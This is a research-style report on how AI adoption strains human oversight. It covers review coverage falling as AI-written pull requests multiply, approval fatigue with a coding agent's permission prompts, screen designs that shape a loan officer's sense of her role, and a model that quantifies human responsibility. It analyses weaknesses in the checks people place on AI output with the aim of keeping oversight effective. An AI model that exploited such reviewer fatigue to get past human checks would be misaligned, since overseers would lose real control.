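The best measurements of such a shift come from software development, where programmers submit each code change as a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

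The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then, it labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of developers reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. Their median length also rose from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Early in the study | At the end |
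|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. By a rough calculation from these figures, the number that received a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers by the end, so the number of pull requests each person commented on hardly rose. This agrees with He and colleagues' finding that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

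The developers therefore seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, much like the credit-card reviewer's 105 files. When more work arrived, they approved more of it without comment, and the company passed much of the rest to software. Late in the study, it began approving some pull requests automatically. Detailed review also became slower. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of the pull requests that received it took more than about 63 hours from start to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026.

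Yet the company's records show no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written code soon after merging it. Developers submitted more bug fixes in the following week, but they also submitted more new features, and the two increases were nearly equal.

Much of the earlier human review may have caught little that software could not, in which case reviewing fewer changes by hand was sensible. The records fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if the harm were slow or hard to see. A high merge rate is weak evidence of quality once approval has become easier. Counts of reverted changes miss unnoticed faults and code that will be hard to maintain. Code review also helps colleagues learn how the product works, and a company could lose that knowledge long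 before the loss caused an error.

The study is observational and covers one company, which did not limit spending on AI tools. He and colleagues regard its gains in output as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. They measured how much work reached reviewers but not whether the reviewers felt overloaded. A developer who approves a change in seconds because an AI system has already examined it may feel less pressure than before. For a company in this position, He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review.

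This evidence is compatible with the experiment by Maisch and colleagues. AI can reduce the load on the person who uses it and increase the load on whoever receives the result. In the software company, these were often the same people, since developers write code and review that of others. A survey that asked only about their total workload could therefore show no change, even if they spent less time writing code and more time reviewing it.

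### Longer hours and mental fatigue

Reviewers who can't finish their work in time may work longer instead of checking less. At the software company, the share of activity outside a developer's usual hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent, and the average developer was active on about one more day a month. Weekend work rose from 0.3 to 0.6 days a month. These increases are fairly small, and they may overstate the extra time, because every additional pull request leaves another timestamp. The figures also combine writing code with reviewing it, so they cannot show that reviewing caused the longer hours.

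Many other publications link AI to more intense work. Schulte, Kander and colleagues (2026), in *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, reviewed 216 sources on possible harms to workers from AI. Of these, 99 discussed stress, fatigue or poor work-life balance from intensified work, and 52 of the 99 were primary research. Only job loss and related economic harms were discussed in more sources (120).

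As Schulte and colleagues point out, these numbers measure how much people have written about a problem, not how common or severe it is. The review left out publications that dealt only with benefits to workers, so it could not weigh reduced workloads like those in the German experiment against increased ones. Most of the primary studies it included were one-time surveys, which, like the Chinese survey of radiologists' burnout, cannot show whether AI caused the strain. The review also puts stress, fatigue and work-life balance into one category, so its count does not separate mental fatigue from long hours.

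A more useful study would follow reviewers from before their organisation introduced an AI system until some months after. It would record how many items reached each person, how long they spent on each and how tired they felt at the end of the day. If fatigue rose with the number of items while total hours stayed the same, the checking itself would be a more likely cause than a longer day.

### Approving hundreds of small requests

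Attention can also fail when there is plenty of time. Some AI agents ask the user's permission before each risky step of a task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, explains that Claude Code asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Users had to click "approve" so often that they could develop *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

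Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic suggests that manual review can become a habit, though it acknowledges most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate alone cannot show whether people are paying attention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A careful user might refuse those 10 and another 20 that merely look odd, while an inattentive user might refuse 30 harmless requests and approve all 10 dangerous ones. Both approve 97 per cent of the requests. To tell them apart, someone has to include requests known to be dangerous and count how many the user refuses. The bank could test its credit-card reviewer similarly by adding a few applications with known errors to his queue.

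To address this, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several of its plans, so that Claude Code can work longer without asking the user. The company reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. It has a commercial interest in that result, since it also advertises that business customers using auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests. The result is still plausible, because a tired person who approves nearly everything is easy to outperform.

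Calculating overload from minutes alone can miss approval fatigue. If a user needs five seconds for each request, 200 requests take less than 17 minutes, so the calculation used for the credit-card queue would show no overload. More time would not help her much, because the number of nearly identical decisions wears down her attention. Fewer requests might help, if the remaining ones are those that need a person's judgement. But if she is still accountable for everything the agent does, each request removed leaves her responsible for a step she may never see.

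## How screen layout and workflow signal a person's role

Under her job description, a loan officer decides on applications, but she learns much of the job from the screen she uses all day. If each file opens with a verdict and a button marked "Confirm", she may reasonably conclude that the decision is already final and the bank only wants her to confirm it. The screen's designers have then helped define her role, even if they only meant to save her time.

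The European AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports workshops in which participants carried out an oversight task and then discussed what they needed from the screen. The paper treats the interface as one of the conditions that determine whether oversight works.

### Two screens for the same duty

Suppose the bank's written rule is that the officer decides every application, treats the system's recommendation as advice and signs the result. Two design teams could both follow this rule and still build very different screens:

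| Feature | First screen | Second screen |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The recommendation appears as soon as she opens the file | She reads the file and enters her own view, then sees the recommendation |
| Preselected option | The recommended decision | None |
| Buttons | One large button, "Confirm" | Two equal buttons, "Approve loan" and "Refuse loan" |
| Reasons | She must write one only if she departs from the recommendation | She picks one from a short list for every decision |
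| Name | In a log that she never sees | Beside the words "Decided by" on the letter to the applicant |
| Evidence | A risk score and three figures, with the documents behind a link | Each figure beside the document it came from |

With the first screen, the officer appears to be confirming the software's decision, and her job is to stop it if something looks absurd. With the second, she appears to be making the decision herself with some advice. A third design could suggest that she is a checker. It would still show the recommendation first, but she would have to compare each figure with its document before a button marked "Figures checked" became active.

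A screen with equal buttons for approving and refusing a loan can misrepresent a worker's role. *From Tool to Agent* reports interviews with five people in finance, including a loan officer and two branch managers, whose employers used automated underwriting. The software approved or refused each loan, and the workers had to explain the result to the customer. One banker pointed out that customers ask her, not the system, why they were refused. Equal buttons would have suggested a power she did not have. To explain the decision, she needed a screen that showed the main grounds for the refusal and the changes that might lead to a different result.

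### Her judgement before or after the system's

People often give too much weight to the first information they receive, a tendency called anchoring. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested whether this happens with AI summaries of product reviews. They asked 278 American adults to imagine buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants first saw each product's description. Half then saw an AI summary followed by customer reviews, and the others saw the reviews first. After each step, all participants rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales.

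The researchers rewrote real Amazon summaries to reverse their verdicts, so a glowing summary could accompany bad reviews. When the two conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews. But the summary had more influence when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had influenced them more.

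The loan officer's documents correspond to the reviews in the experiment, and the recommendation corresponds to the summary. If the same pattern holds, she will be less swayed by the recommendation when she reads the documents first. She could also recover from a misleading recommendation by reading the documents afterwards, as the shoppers did with the reviews. However, the experiment showed both sources to every participant, while the first screen puts the documents behind a link that an officer with twelve minutes per file may not open. The risk from showing the recommendation first could therefore be greater at the bank than in the experiment. It could also be smaller, because the participants were not professionals and a payslip is harder to dispute than a stranger's product review.

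The second screen also makes the officer commit to an answer before she sees the recommendation. This is separate from showing her the documents first, which a designer could do without asking for her view. Researchers often collect a first answer so they can compare it with the final one and measure how far the advice moved someone. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a person's profile, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI system's prediction with an explanation, and answered again. This sequence is called the judge-advisor system. Everyone in the experiment gave a first answer, so the results cannot show whether having to give one makes people rely on AI more sensibly.

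*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides some evidence of how a first answer might matter, based on 206 cases in which one of 27 participants had first answered differently from the AI system. For each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds that the participant would switch to the system's answer were 42 per cent lower. A participant with an even chance of switching at one level of confidence would have about a 37 per cent chance at the next level up.

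The researchers ran this analysis after the fact on a small sample and did not assign anyone to be confident. They also adjusted for whether each answer was right, so the result does not show that the confident participants were wise to keep their answers. An officer who has committed herself to a decision may be harder to talk out of it, whether it is good or bad. This would be an example of the bolstering that Tetlock and his colleagues described.

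Giving a first answer may make the officer feel more like a decision-maker, because she has her own view to compare with the system's. But this probably depends on what the bank does with that answer. If nobody looks at her first answers, she may start clicking "approve" on every file just to reach the recommendation. The bank could detect this by checking how long she had the documents open before she answered.

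### Preselected options, buttons and reasons

When the screen preselects the recommended decision, an officer who agrees after careful thought and one who has stopped reading leave the same record. Without a preselected option, both have to select a decision, though the inattentive officer can still copy the recommendation. An officer may also take a preselected option as a sign of what the bank expects from her.

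A recommendation can become the default even when no option is preselected. A recruiting director in *From Tool to Agent* said his team usually started from the AI system's recommendation and went along with it unless someone objected very strongly. He said "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". So removing the preselection from the officer's screen would achieve little if her colleagues still questioned only the people who disagreed with the system.

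The wording of a button can also suggest who has decided. "Confirm" implies that a decision already exists, because it refers to the recommendation, while "Approve loan" refers to the loan itself. "Accept" is particularly unclear because clicking it when the system recommends a refusal turns the applicant down, which a tired officer could easily get wrong. "Mark as checked" describes the officer's work as an examination, but it also records that she examined the file, whether or not she had time to. These are inferences from ordinary language, as none of the experiments in this section compared button labels.

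Even if a button is well worded, a loan officer who clicks it may not feel that she caused the outcome. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) adapted an earlier experiment with two people by replacing one of them with a computer. Participants did not instinctively feel agency, the sense of causing something by one's own action, over what happened when the computer carried out their commands. The researchers distinguish this instinctive feeling from the judgement a person makes on reflection, and recommend that designers encourage people to stop and consider their responsibility. When an officer clicks "Refuse loan", the software writes and sends a letter. Showing her the letter before it goes out would give her a moment to reflect, though the researchers did not test that design.

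Requiring written reasons adds work to following a recommendation, departing from it, or both. Suppose the officer departs from five of the day's forty recommendations and needs two minutes to write each reason.

- If she writes reasons only for departures, they take 10 minutes a day.
- If she writes one for every decision, they take 80 minutes, a sixth of an eight-hour day.
- If she picks a reason from a list in ten seconds, all forty take less than seven minutes.
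- If the software also asks for a written reason for five accepted recommendations, chosen at random after she has decided, the total is 20 minutes.

The bank has an obvious reason to ask for explanations only when the officer disagrees with the system, since those are the decisions it needs explained. But disagreeing then takes her two minutes longer than agreeing, in a day that is already too short. Asking her to explain randomly chosen acceptances as well makes the two choices more equal and adds only a little work. She doesn't know which acceptances she will have to explain, so she has a reason to be ready to explain any of them. Choosing an explanation from the list takes less time, but she could soon be choosing the same item every time.

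Requiring the officer to give reasons only when she departs from the system fits her duty if the bank wants her to follow it unless she finds a clear error. The requirement is a mistake if, under the written rule, she decides and the system advises.

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which people should be able to find and use the controls for intervening as easily as an emergency stop button and have a simple way to reverse what the system did. By this standard, a compulsory text box that appears only when the officer disagrees is an obstacle. The paper also requires the interface to show how the person and the system share responsibility and control before, during and after an intervention. These design principles are not backed by an experiment showing that reviewers who use such an interface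 understand their duties better.

### What she can see

The officer needs to see only the recommendation if her job is to confirm it. She needs the evidence the software used if she has to check the recommendation, and she may also need facts the software did not use if she has to decide for herself.

The two branch managers in *From Tool to Agent* described customers who had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or an event tied to medical insurance. The managers could tell from experience that the software had missed something important about these people, but they had few ways to add the context or change the result. A box for circumstances missing from the file would show an officer that her knowledge counts, as long as what she writes there can affect the decision. If it can't, she will probably stop filling it in.

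A radiologist in the same interviews wanted the software to warn him when a feature of a scan, such as slice thickness, might make the software's reading less reliable. The bank's software could similarly note that the payslip was blurred and the income figure is uncertain. The officer would then know what to check, which she couldn't learn from an overall risk score. The radiologist also thought that experts and trainees needed different information. An experienced officer might want only the note, while a new one might need an explanation of why the figure matters.

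More information does not necessarily change how people use a system. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared how far participants followed AI suggestions before and after the researchers added some form of support. When the support was a display of the AI system's confidence, reliance rose significantly. Participants agreed with the system more when it was right and relied on it less when it was wrong. When the support was detailed reasoning, participants found it helpful, but their reliance stayed fairly stable. Because the phase with support came second, practice may have contributed to the result for confidence, although practice alone would presumably have had a similar effect when the support was reasoning.

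A confidence figure is useful only if the system is usually right when its confidence is high. It may also affect the officer's idea of her role. If the screen shows "97% confident" next to a recommendation, she may assume the file needs no further work from her. A low figure may make the decision seem hers. The same screen could therefore suggest different roles for different files, even though the bank's rule never changed.

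### Supervising, taking advice or working it out together

The features described so far usually come in combinations. Sadeghian, Uhde and Hassenzahl (2024) compared three such combinations, which they called supervisory, advisory and interactive, and measured both accountability and how meaningful people found the job. Applied to the bank, the arrangements might look like this:

- *Supervisory*: the software processes the applications, and the officer watches and steps in when necessary.
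- *Advisory*: the software recommends a decision, and the officer makes it.
- *Interactive*: the officer and the software exchange partial results. She might ask it to recalculate the risk without last year's overtime pay, and then question the new figure.

In an experiment that Tao and colleagues cite, people found interactive work more meaningful than supervision. The difference is hard to attribute to any one feature, because people who work interactively have more to do, see more of the reasoning and make more choices. Any of these could make the work more meaningful, and each may affect accountability differently.

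Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, isolated one of these differences more closely. They had 800 people prepare for a humanitarian negotiation from 15 case documents, under time pressure, and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group had only the documents and a notepad, and a second also had a chatbot. The other two had AI analysis organised by the same professional framework, which covered points such as where the two sides agree and what interests lie behind their stated positions. For one of these groups, the AI system had completed the analysis before they began. The other started with an empty framework, which the system filled in as they told it what to look into.

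Afterwards, the researchers removed the documents and the AI system and asked written questions about the case. Participants could still consult their own notes and transcripts. The groups with AI covered more of the important points than the group without it, and the groups with the framework covered more than the group with only a chatbot. The two framework groups did about equally well, but the people who built up the analysis step by step asked for a wider range of analyses and felt the task took less effort than those who received the finished analysis.

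Ma and colleagues also distinguished *decision agency*, the sense of controlling how the work proceeds, from *psychological ownership*, the sense that the resulting work is one's own. In earlier research they cite, people felt less ownership when they passively used AI-generated content than when they wrote a draft first and then asked AI to refine it. They note that people can direct the process without feeling that the AI system's output is their own. The loan officer using the second screen might likewise feel free to choose and still regard the assessment behind her choice as the software's work.

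Participants who steered the analysis still rarely asked to verify or challenge it. The framework improved several parts of the preparation, but not the coverage of risks in a proposed package. Ma and colleagues cite earlier research on how decision aids can lead people to focus on the points listed and overlook those omitted. If a bank gave its officer a checklist of income, debts and repayment history, she might get better at assessing all three but worse at noticing a forged document.

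The participants were online volunteers, and most were probably not professional negotiators. They also did not have to conduct the negotiation or answer for its result. Someone who signs her name to the outcome might feel more ownership than they did, or might resent signing for work that doesn't feel like hers.

### Cues that make the user feel accountable

Showing the officer's name on the letter is meant to make her feel accountable. The best test of such cues comes from a system without AI. In *Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts*, Vance, Lowry and Eggett (2015) studied whether changes to the screen would discourage employees of a large private university from looking up or sharing academic records without permission. These employees could open the records of about 1.5 million people.

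They designed four additions to the login screen, each based on one element of accountability theory:

- *Identifiability*: the employee's own photograph, name, staff number, job title and department.
- *Expectation of evaluation*: signs that someone assesses how employees use the system.
- *Awareness of monitoring*: signs that the system records what the employee does.
- *Social presence*: signs that other people are using the system at the same time.

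Each addition could be present or absent, which gives 16 possible screens. The 318 employees who completed the survey first rated how accountable they felt in the existing system. They then read a story about a colleague who broke the access rules, for instance by giving a woman her husband's transcript so she could meet a deadline for his application. Each employee saw four screens, chosen at random, and for each one reported how likely they would be to do what the colleague did and how accountable they would feel.

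Vance and colleagues measured accountability with three statements, including "I would be held accountable for my actions in the ARS system" (ARS was the records system). Employees rated each from 1 to 7, so the total could range from 3 to 21.

| Cue on the screen | Average rise in accountability score | Share of the 18-point spread |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | 0.79 | 4.4% |
| Expectation of evaluation | 1.12 | 6.2% |
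| Awareness of monitoring | 1.21 | 6.7% |
| Social presence | 0.32 | 1.8% |

All four effects were statistically significant, and together they add up to about 19 per cent of the 18-point range. Vance and colleagues also report that accountability rose by 26.3 per cent on average across the screens, but they appear to have divided a rise of 1.58 points by the 6-point range of a single question. On the 18-point range, the rise is about 9 per cent, which fits the table better because a random screen contained two of the four cues on average.

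Employees who felt more accountable also said they were less likely to break the rules. Their stated likelihood, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell by 0.187 for each extra point of accountability. Together, the four cues should therefore lower it by about 0.6 through accountability. Vance and colleagues call the effect very large, but they calculate it from the entire range of changes in their data, which is far wider than the change the cues produced.

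They also conclude that three of the cues worked entirely through accountability, with identifiability as the exception. Their own rule gives the opposite result, because the figures show an additional effect, unexplained by accountability, for those three cues but not for identifiability. Some employees may simply have been more afraid of getting caught.

The researchers tested the cues on people who used the real system every day, which is a strength. But the employees looked at screenshots with the cues labelled, and reported only what they thought they would do. An employee who saw her own photograph at every login might stop noticing it after a month. Only 27 per cent of the staff approached completed the survey.

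The results are also harder to apply to a reviewer than to a university employee tempted to look up a friend's grades. The employee knows that an accountable person would leave the record closed. A loan officer who feels accountable could examine the file more closely, but she could also follow the system because that seems easier to defend, so the results don't settle whether accountability pressure improves checking. The effect probably also depends on what the cue is about. A running total of signed decisions in the corner of her screen is a monitoring cue, and it would make her feel accountable for her speed.

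### Cues that make the system look accountable

Adam (2022), in *Accountability-Based User Interface Design Artifacts and Their Implications for User Acceptance*, applied the same four elements to an AI service that advises people on decisions. Adam started from a different problem, that people hesitate to follow AI advice even when it is reliable. One proposed explanation was that they could not tell how accountable the service was for its advice. He therefore designed cues that emphasised the service's accountability and tested them in a similar survey with 629 participants. Each type of cue made participants see the service as more accountable, which made them more willing to follow its advice.

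The two studies use the same theory to change beliefs about different parties. The employees in the 2015 study came to feel more accountable themselves, while Adam's participants came to see the service as more accountable. The following invented cues for the bank show how similar the two kinds can look:

| Element | Cue about the officer | Cue about the AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | "Decided by", with her name and photograph | "Model maintained by the credit risk team", with a named contact |
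| Evaluation | "A colleague reviews some of your decisions each month" | "Independent auditors review this model each year" |
| Monitoring | A log of the files she opened and changed | A log of the model's recommendations and known errors |
| Social presence | Icons of colleagues who are online | An icon showing that a support specialist is online |

An officer who sees the cues about herself has reason to think the decision is hers. One who sees the cues about the service may think that others have already checked the recommendation and will answer for it if it is wrong. She could then follow good advice more readily, which was Adam's aim, but also bad advice. Greater compliance helps only where the system's advice is better than her own judgement.

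The cues about the service can also mislead. Software cannot answer for a loan, so an AI service can be accountable only if the people behind it are. Naming the credit risk team on the screen gives the officer accurate, useful information if that team answers for errors in the model. But if the bank's rules make her answer for everything in the file, the same line may reassure her about a risk she still carries.

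A designer could put both kinds of cue on one screen, and a bank might well want this, since it wants its officers to be careful and to use the software it bought. The two studies tested the cues separately, so they cannot show how a reviewer would interpret them together. She might conclude that she and the credit risk team share the responsibility, even though the bank has never said so.

Cues can also address the people who build a system. Schmidt, Bartsch and Adam (2023), in *The Role of Process and Outcome Accountability Claims*, examined visual arguments inside the software that programmers use to write code and concluded that they are useful for promoting AI developers' accountability. At the bank, such cues would reach the team that trained the model whose mistakes the officer is supposed to catch.

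### From the layout to the role

The argument about the two screens is that a layout changes what the officer believes her role to be, and that this belief then changes what she does. Most of the experiments measure how layout affects behaviour, or a feeling related to the role, without measuring the belief itself.

| Feature | What researchers have tested | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
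| AI output first | Wang and colleagues found that summaries had more influence when they came first | Reviewers who see the recommendation first think of themselves as confirming it |
| Required first answer | The two 2026 studies collected first answers but did not test the effect of requiring them | Answering first makes reviewers see the decision as theirs |
| Preselected option, button wording | Nothing in these experiments | Both suggest whether a decision already exists |
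| Reasons for departures only | Interviews in *From Tool to Agent*, but no experiment | The rule makes agreement seem like the reviewer's normal duty |
| Name, evaluation, monitoring, presence | Vance and colleagues found that each raised felt accountability | Reviewers who feel accountable believe that they are the ones deciding |
| Visible evidence | *Engaging with AI* found that confidence levels changed reliance | Seeing the documents makes reviewers believe that checking them is their job |
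| Step-by-step analysis | Ma and colleagues found a wider range of requests and less effort than with a completed analysis | Reviewers who steer the analysis regard its conclusion as their own |

The last inference is uncertain, because people can direct an analysis without feeling that its content is theirs. The inference about felt accountability is also weaker than it seems, because a person can feel accountable for something she believes she only confirmed. If the bank added the officer's photograph to the first screen and changed nothing else, she might worry more about each loan but still think her job was to press the button.

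Researchers could test whether screen layout changes how loan officers understand their role by giving two groups the same written rule and different screens. After a week, they would ask each officer who had decided her last ten loans and who was supposed to check the income figures. If the groups answered differently, the difference would come from the screens, since the rule was the same.

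## Measuring how much of a result is the person's doing

A loan officer who says she decided her last ten loans may be wrong about how much her input mattered. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a way to calculate a person's causal responsibility, which they define as the person's unique share in determining the outcome. By "outcome" they mean the action taken, such as approving a loan, not what happens afterwards, such as a default.

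### The formula

The model relies on *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. Imagine guessing the officer's next decision without knowing anything about the file. If she approves every loan, there is nothing to guess and the entropy is 0. If she approves half of them, guessing is like calling a coin toss, and the entropy is 1 bit, the most that two options allow. If she approves nine in ten, a guess of "approved" is usually right, and the entropy is about 0.47 bits. For a choice *X* whose options have probabilities *p*(*x*), the formula is

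*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

Now imagine seeing everything the software did with the file before guessing. Douer and Meyer attribute whatever uncertainty remains to the person, and divide it by the total uncertainty:

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*₁ … *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) ÷ *H*(*Z*)

*Z* is the action taken, and the vertical bar means "once the terms after it are known". The *Y* terms are the machine's part: the information it acquired (*Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ), its analysis (*Y*ₐ) and the action it selected (*Y*ₛ). The result is 0 when the machine's part fully determines the action and 1 when the action is independent of the machine.

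If the machine only makes a recommendation *Y* and the person makes the final choice *X*, the formula reduces to *H*(*X* | *Y*) ÷ *H*(*X*). A bank could estimate this from its records of the software's recommendations and the officer's decisions.

### A reviewer who sometimes departs from the system

Suppose the software recommends approval for half of the applications, and the officer departs from approvals and refusals equally often. The two outcomes are then equally likely, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Her share is simply the uncertainty about whether she will depart. If she does so in 5 per cent of cases, it is

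−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.22 + 0.07 = 0.29.

| Departures from the system | Files out of 40 | Her share |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 2 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 8 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 20 | 1 |
| Always | 40 | 0 |

Rare departures are hard to predict, so even two a day leave a good deal of uncertainty. The person's share of the result is therefore not the percentage of decisions she changed.

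In the last row, an officer who reversed every recommendation would change every result, yet her share would be 0, because anyone who saw the recommendation could predict her decision. The same applies if she overrides the software whenever its risk score falls within a certain range. She appears to contribute something if we consider only the recommendations, but the full formula also includes the score, which makes her decisions predictable and her share 0. The model therefore measures how unpredictable a person's choices are given the machine's part. This is a good guide to her influence only if she draws on something the machine does not have when she departs from its recommendations.

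Overrides also count toward the person's share whether or not they are correct. An officer who rolled a 20-sided die and overrode the software whenever it showed a 1 would have a share of 0.29, the same as a colleague who found two real errors a day. Douer and Meyer assume that the combined system contains no internal noise, so all the remaining uncertainty counts as the person's. When they apply the model, they also assume a rational person who knows how reliable the machine is and uses it optimally. Such a person would not override at random, so their predictions avoid this problem, but any figure that a bank calculates from its officers' actual decisions is subject to it.

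An officer can also do careful work and have a share of 0, if she reads every file in full and agrees with the software each time. Her share in the model includes only what she alone adds, and everything on which she and the software would have agreed anyway counts towards the software.

### How the share depends on ability

Douer and Meyer demonstrate the model on an autonomous weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with a person who decides whether to engage them. They describe each party's ability to tell the two apart by its *detection sensitivity*, *d′*. When targets and non-targets produce overlapping ranges of readings, *d′* is the distance between the average reading for each, in standard deviations. An observer with a *d′* of 0 cannot tell targets from non-targets.

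In their calculations, a fifth of the objects are targets, and the person and the machine agree on how bad each kind of error is. The share of an ideally rational person then depends mainly on how the two sensitivities compare:

| Machine's sensitivity compared with the person's | Person's share |
|---|---|
| More than three times as high | Close to 0 |
| More than twice as high | Below 20% |
| Equal, both high | 40–60% |
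| Equal, both low | 60–80% |
| Less than a third | Almost 100% |

A person with poor judgement can therefore have a large share if the machine's judgement is worse. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the person, her share is under 10 per cent, but it rises to between 40 and 50 per cent if different priorities make their thresholds for calling something a target differ widely. She has good reason to discount recommendations based on priorities she does not hold. If the bank's software were tuned to put avoiding defaults above almost everything else, an officer who also cared about lending to sound applicants would override many of its refusals, even if it predicted defaults better than she did.

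The calculations assume that the person and the machine observe unrelated features of the same object, such as its appearance and its radio signature. The bank's officer and software, however, mostly read the same payslip. If she sees only what the software has already used, she has less to add than the table suggests, however capable she is. An officer who knows that a local employer is about to close has information that the software lacks.

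The person's share of the result is the same whether the weapon waits for her approval or fires unless she stops it. These are levels 5 and 6 in the levels of automation described earlier, and they appear to grant very different amounts of authority. Douer and Meyer note that this finding does not account for time. A bank officer who ran out of time would leave the file unsigned if her approval were required, but would let the decision through if it took effect unless she stopped it. At a bank with forty files a day, her share would therefore probably differ between the two arrangements.

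### Experiments with simulated factory inspectors

The table describes an ideal reviewer. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether real people come close to it by comparing three figures: the share of the result that theory attributes to a perfectly rational person, the share measured from what participants did, and participants' own ratings of their contribution.

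In the first experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University acted as factory quality inspectors. Each item appeared on the screen as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be taller. A small square showed a classification system's output, red for defective and green for intact. Participants accepted or rejected each item and lost more points for accepting a defective one than for rejecting an intact one. Each student inspected 100 items with a system that was right about 69 per cent of the time and 100 with one that was right about 87 per cent. The researchers controlled the students' ability by changing how much the heights of defective and intact items overlapped, so that half the students were about as capable as the weaker system and half about as capable as the better one.

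In the second experiment, 30 other students got the harder rectangles and two systems with the same high sensitivity. One system repeated a condition from the first experiment. The other was extremely cautious and flagged almost every defective item, but also 65 per cent of the good ones, so a red square was right only about half the time.

| Participants | System | Theoretical share | Measured share | Own rating (1–7) |
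|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Less accurate (second experiment) | Accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Less accurate (second experiment) | Accurate but overcautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The theoretical and measured averages rise and fall together, with a correlation of .98, but in two of the six rows the measured share is more than three times the prediction. In both rows, weaker participants worked with a much better system and gave its advice too little weight, apparently because they overestimated themselves. Their combined sensitivity with the system was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the coloured square.

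This is a milder form of the random overriding problem. These participants were trying to be right and had some real information, but much of their extra share came from making the results worse. A bank that treated a high share as proof of effective oversight would have picked the wrong people. It would also need to check how accurate the overrides were.

### Contribution and responsibility in people's own eyes

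Participants' ratings of their own contribution had a correlation of .94 with the measured shares across the six rows. Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their contribution quite accurately. The ratings also depended more on how good participants thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. An officer who has heard that the bank's new software is excellent may therefore feel that she adds less, even if she overrides it as often as before.

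However, the experiments measured "subjective responsibility" more narrowly than the name suggests. Participants rated statements about whether they had used the system's indications, whether they had relied on them more than on their own abilities, and whether they could have done as well without the system. The statements did not cover whether participants would have to justify a mistake or deserved blame for one. The results show that people can tell roughly how much they relied on a machine, but they provide little evidence about felt accountability, which could stay high even in an officer who knows she relies on the software for everything.

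Participants also rated the statement "When aided by this system, a human remains responsible for the classification process." Douer and Meyer report that participants rated another person's responsibility much like their own, but they compared the averages after rescaling them, which removes any difference in overall level. Before rescaling, the less accurate participants with the accurate system gave themselves 2.5 and another person 4.3, and the other three combinations in the first experiment also show a gap of at least a point. The wording differed, so the gap may not be a real double standard. Still, the data support only the conclusion that a better system lowers both ratings. The rescaled values were identical in the second experiment, but this is weak support for the reported similarity, because with only two systems the common ways of rescaling make any two measures identical if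 they rank the systems in the same order.

Imagining another user is also different from watching one. For this reason, Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, paired each "actor" with an observer. Both assessed the person's and the automation's capabilities and the person's causal responsibility. This setup is closer to the bank, where a manager or an applicant judges the officer from outside.

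Douer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the model to a common fault at a real dairy factory. The automation was so much more capable than the operator that his best strategy was always to follow it, so his theoretical share of responsibility was zero. Staff in different jobs at the dairy disagreed about how responsible he was, so some of their judgments must have differed from the calculated share. The study covered one scenario at one factory, so it shows how the method works more than how common such disagreements are.

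### In charge on paper

The Georgia Tech method of counting mismatches would miss a position like the dairy operator's. An officer who accepts or rejects each recommendation performs that step herself, so it does not count as a mismatch. But Douer and Meyer point out that a person can have all the authority she needs and still have very little influence. If the software is much better than the officer and she sensibly follows it, her decisions hardly affect the results.

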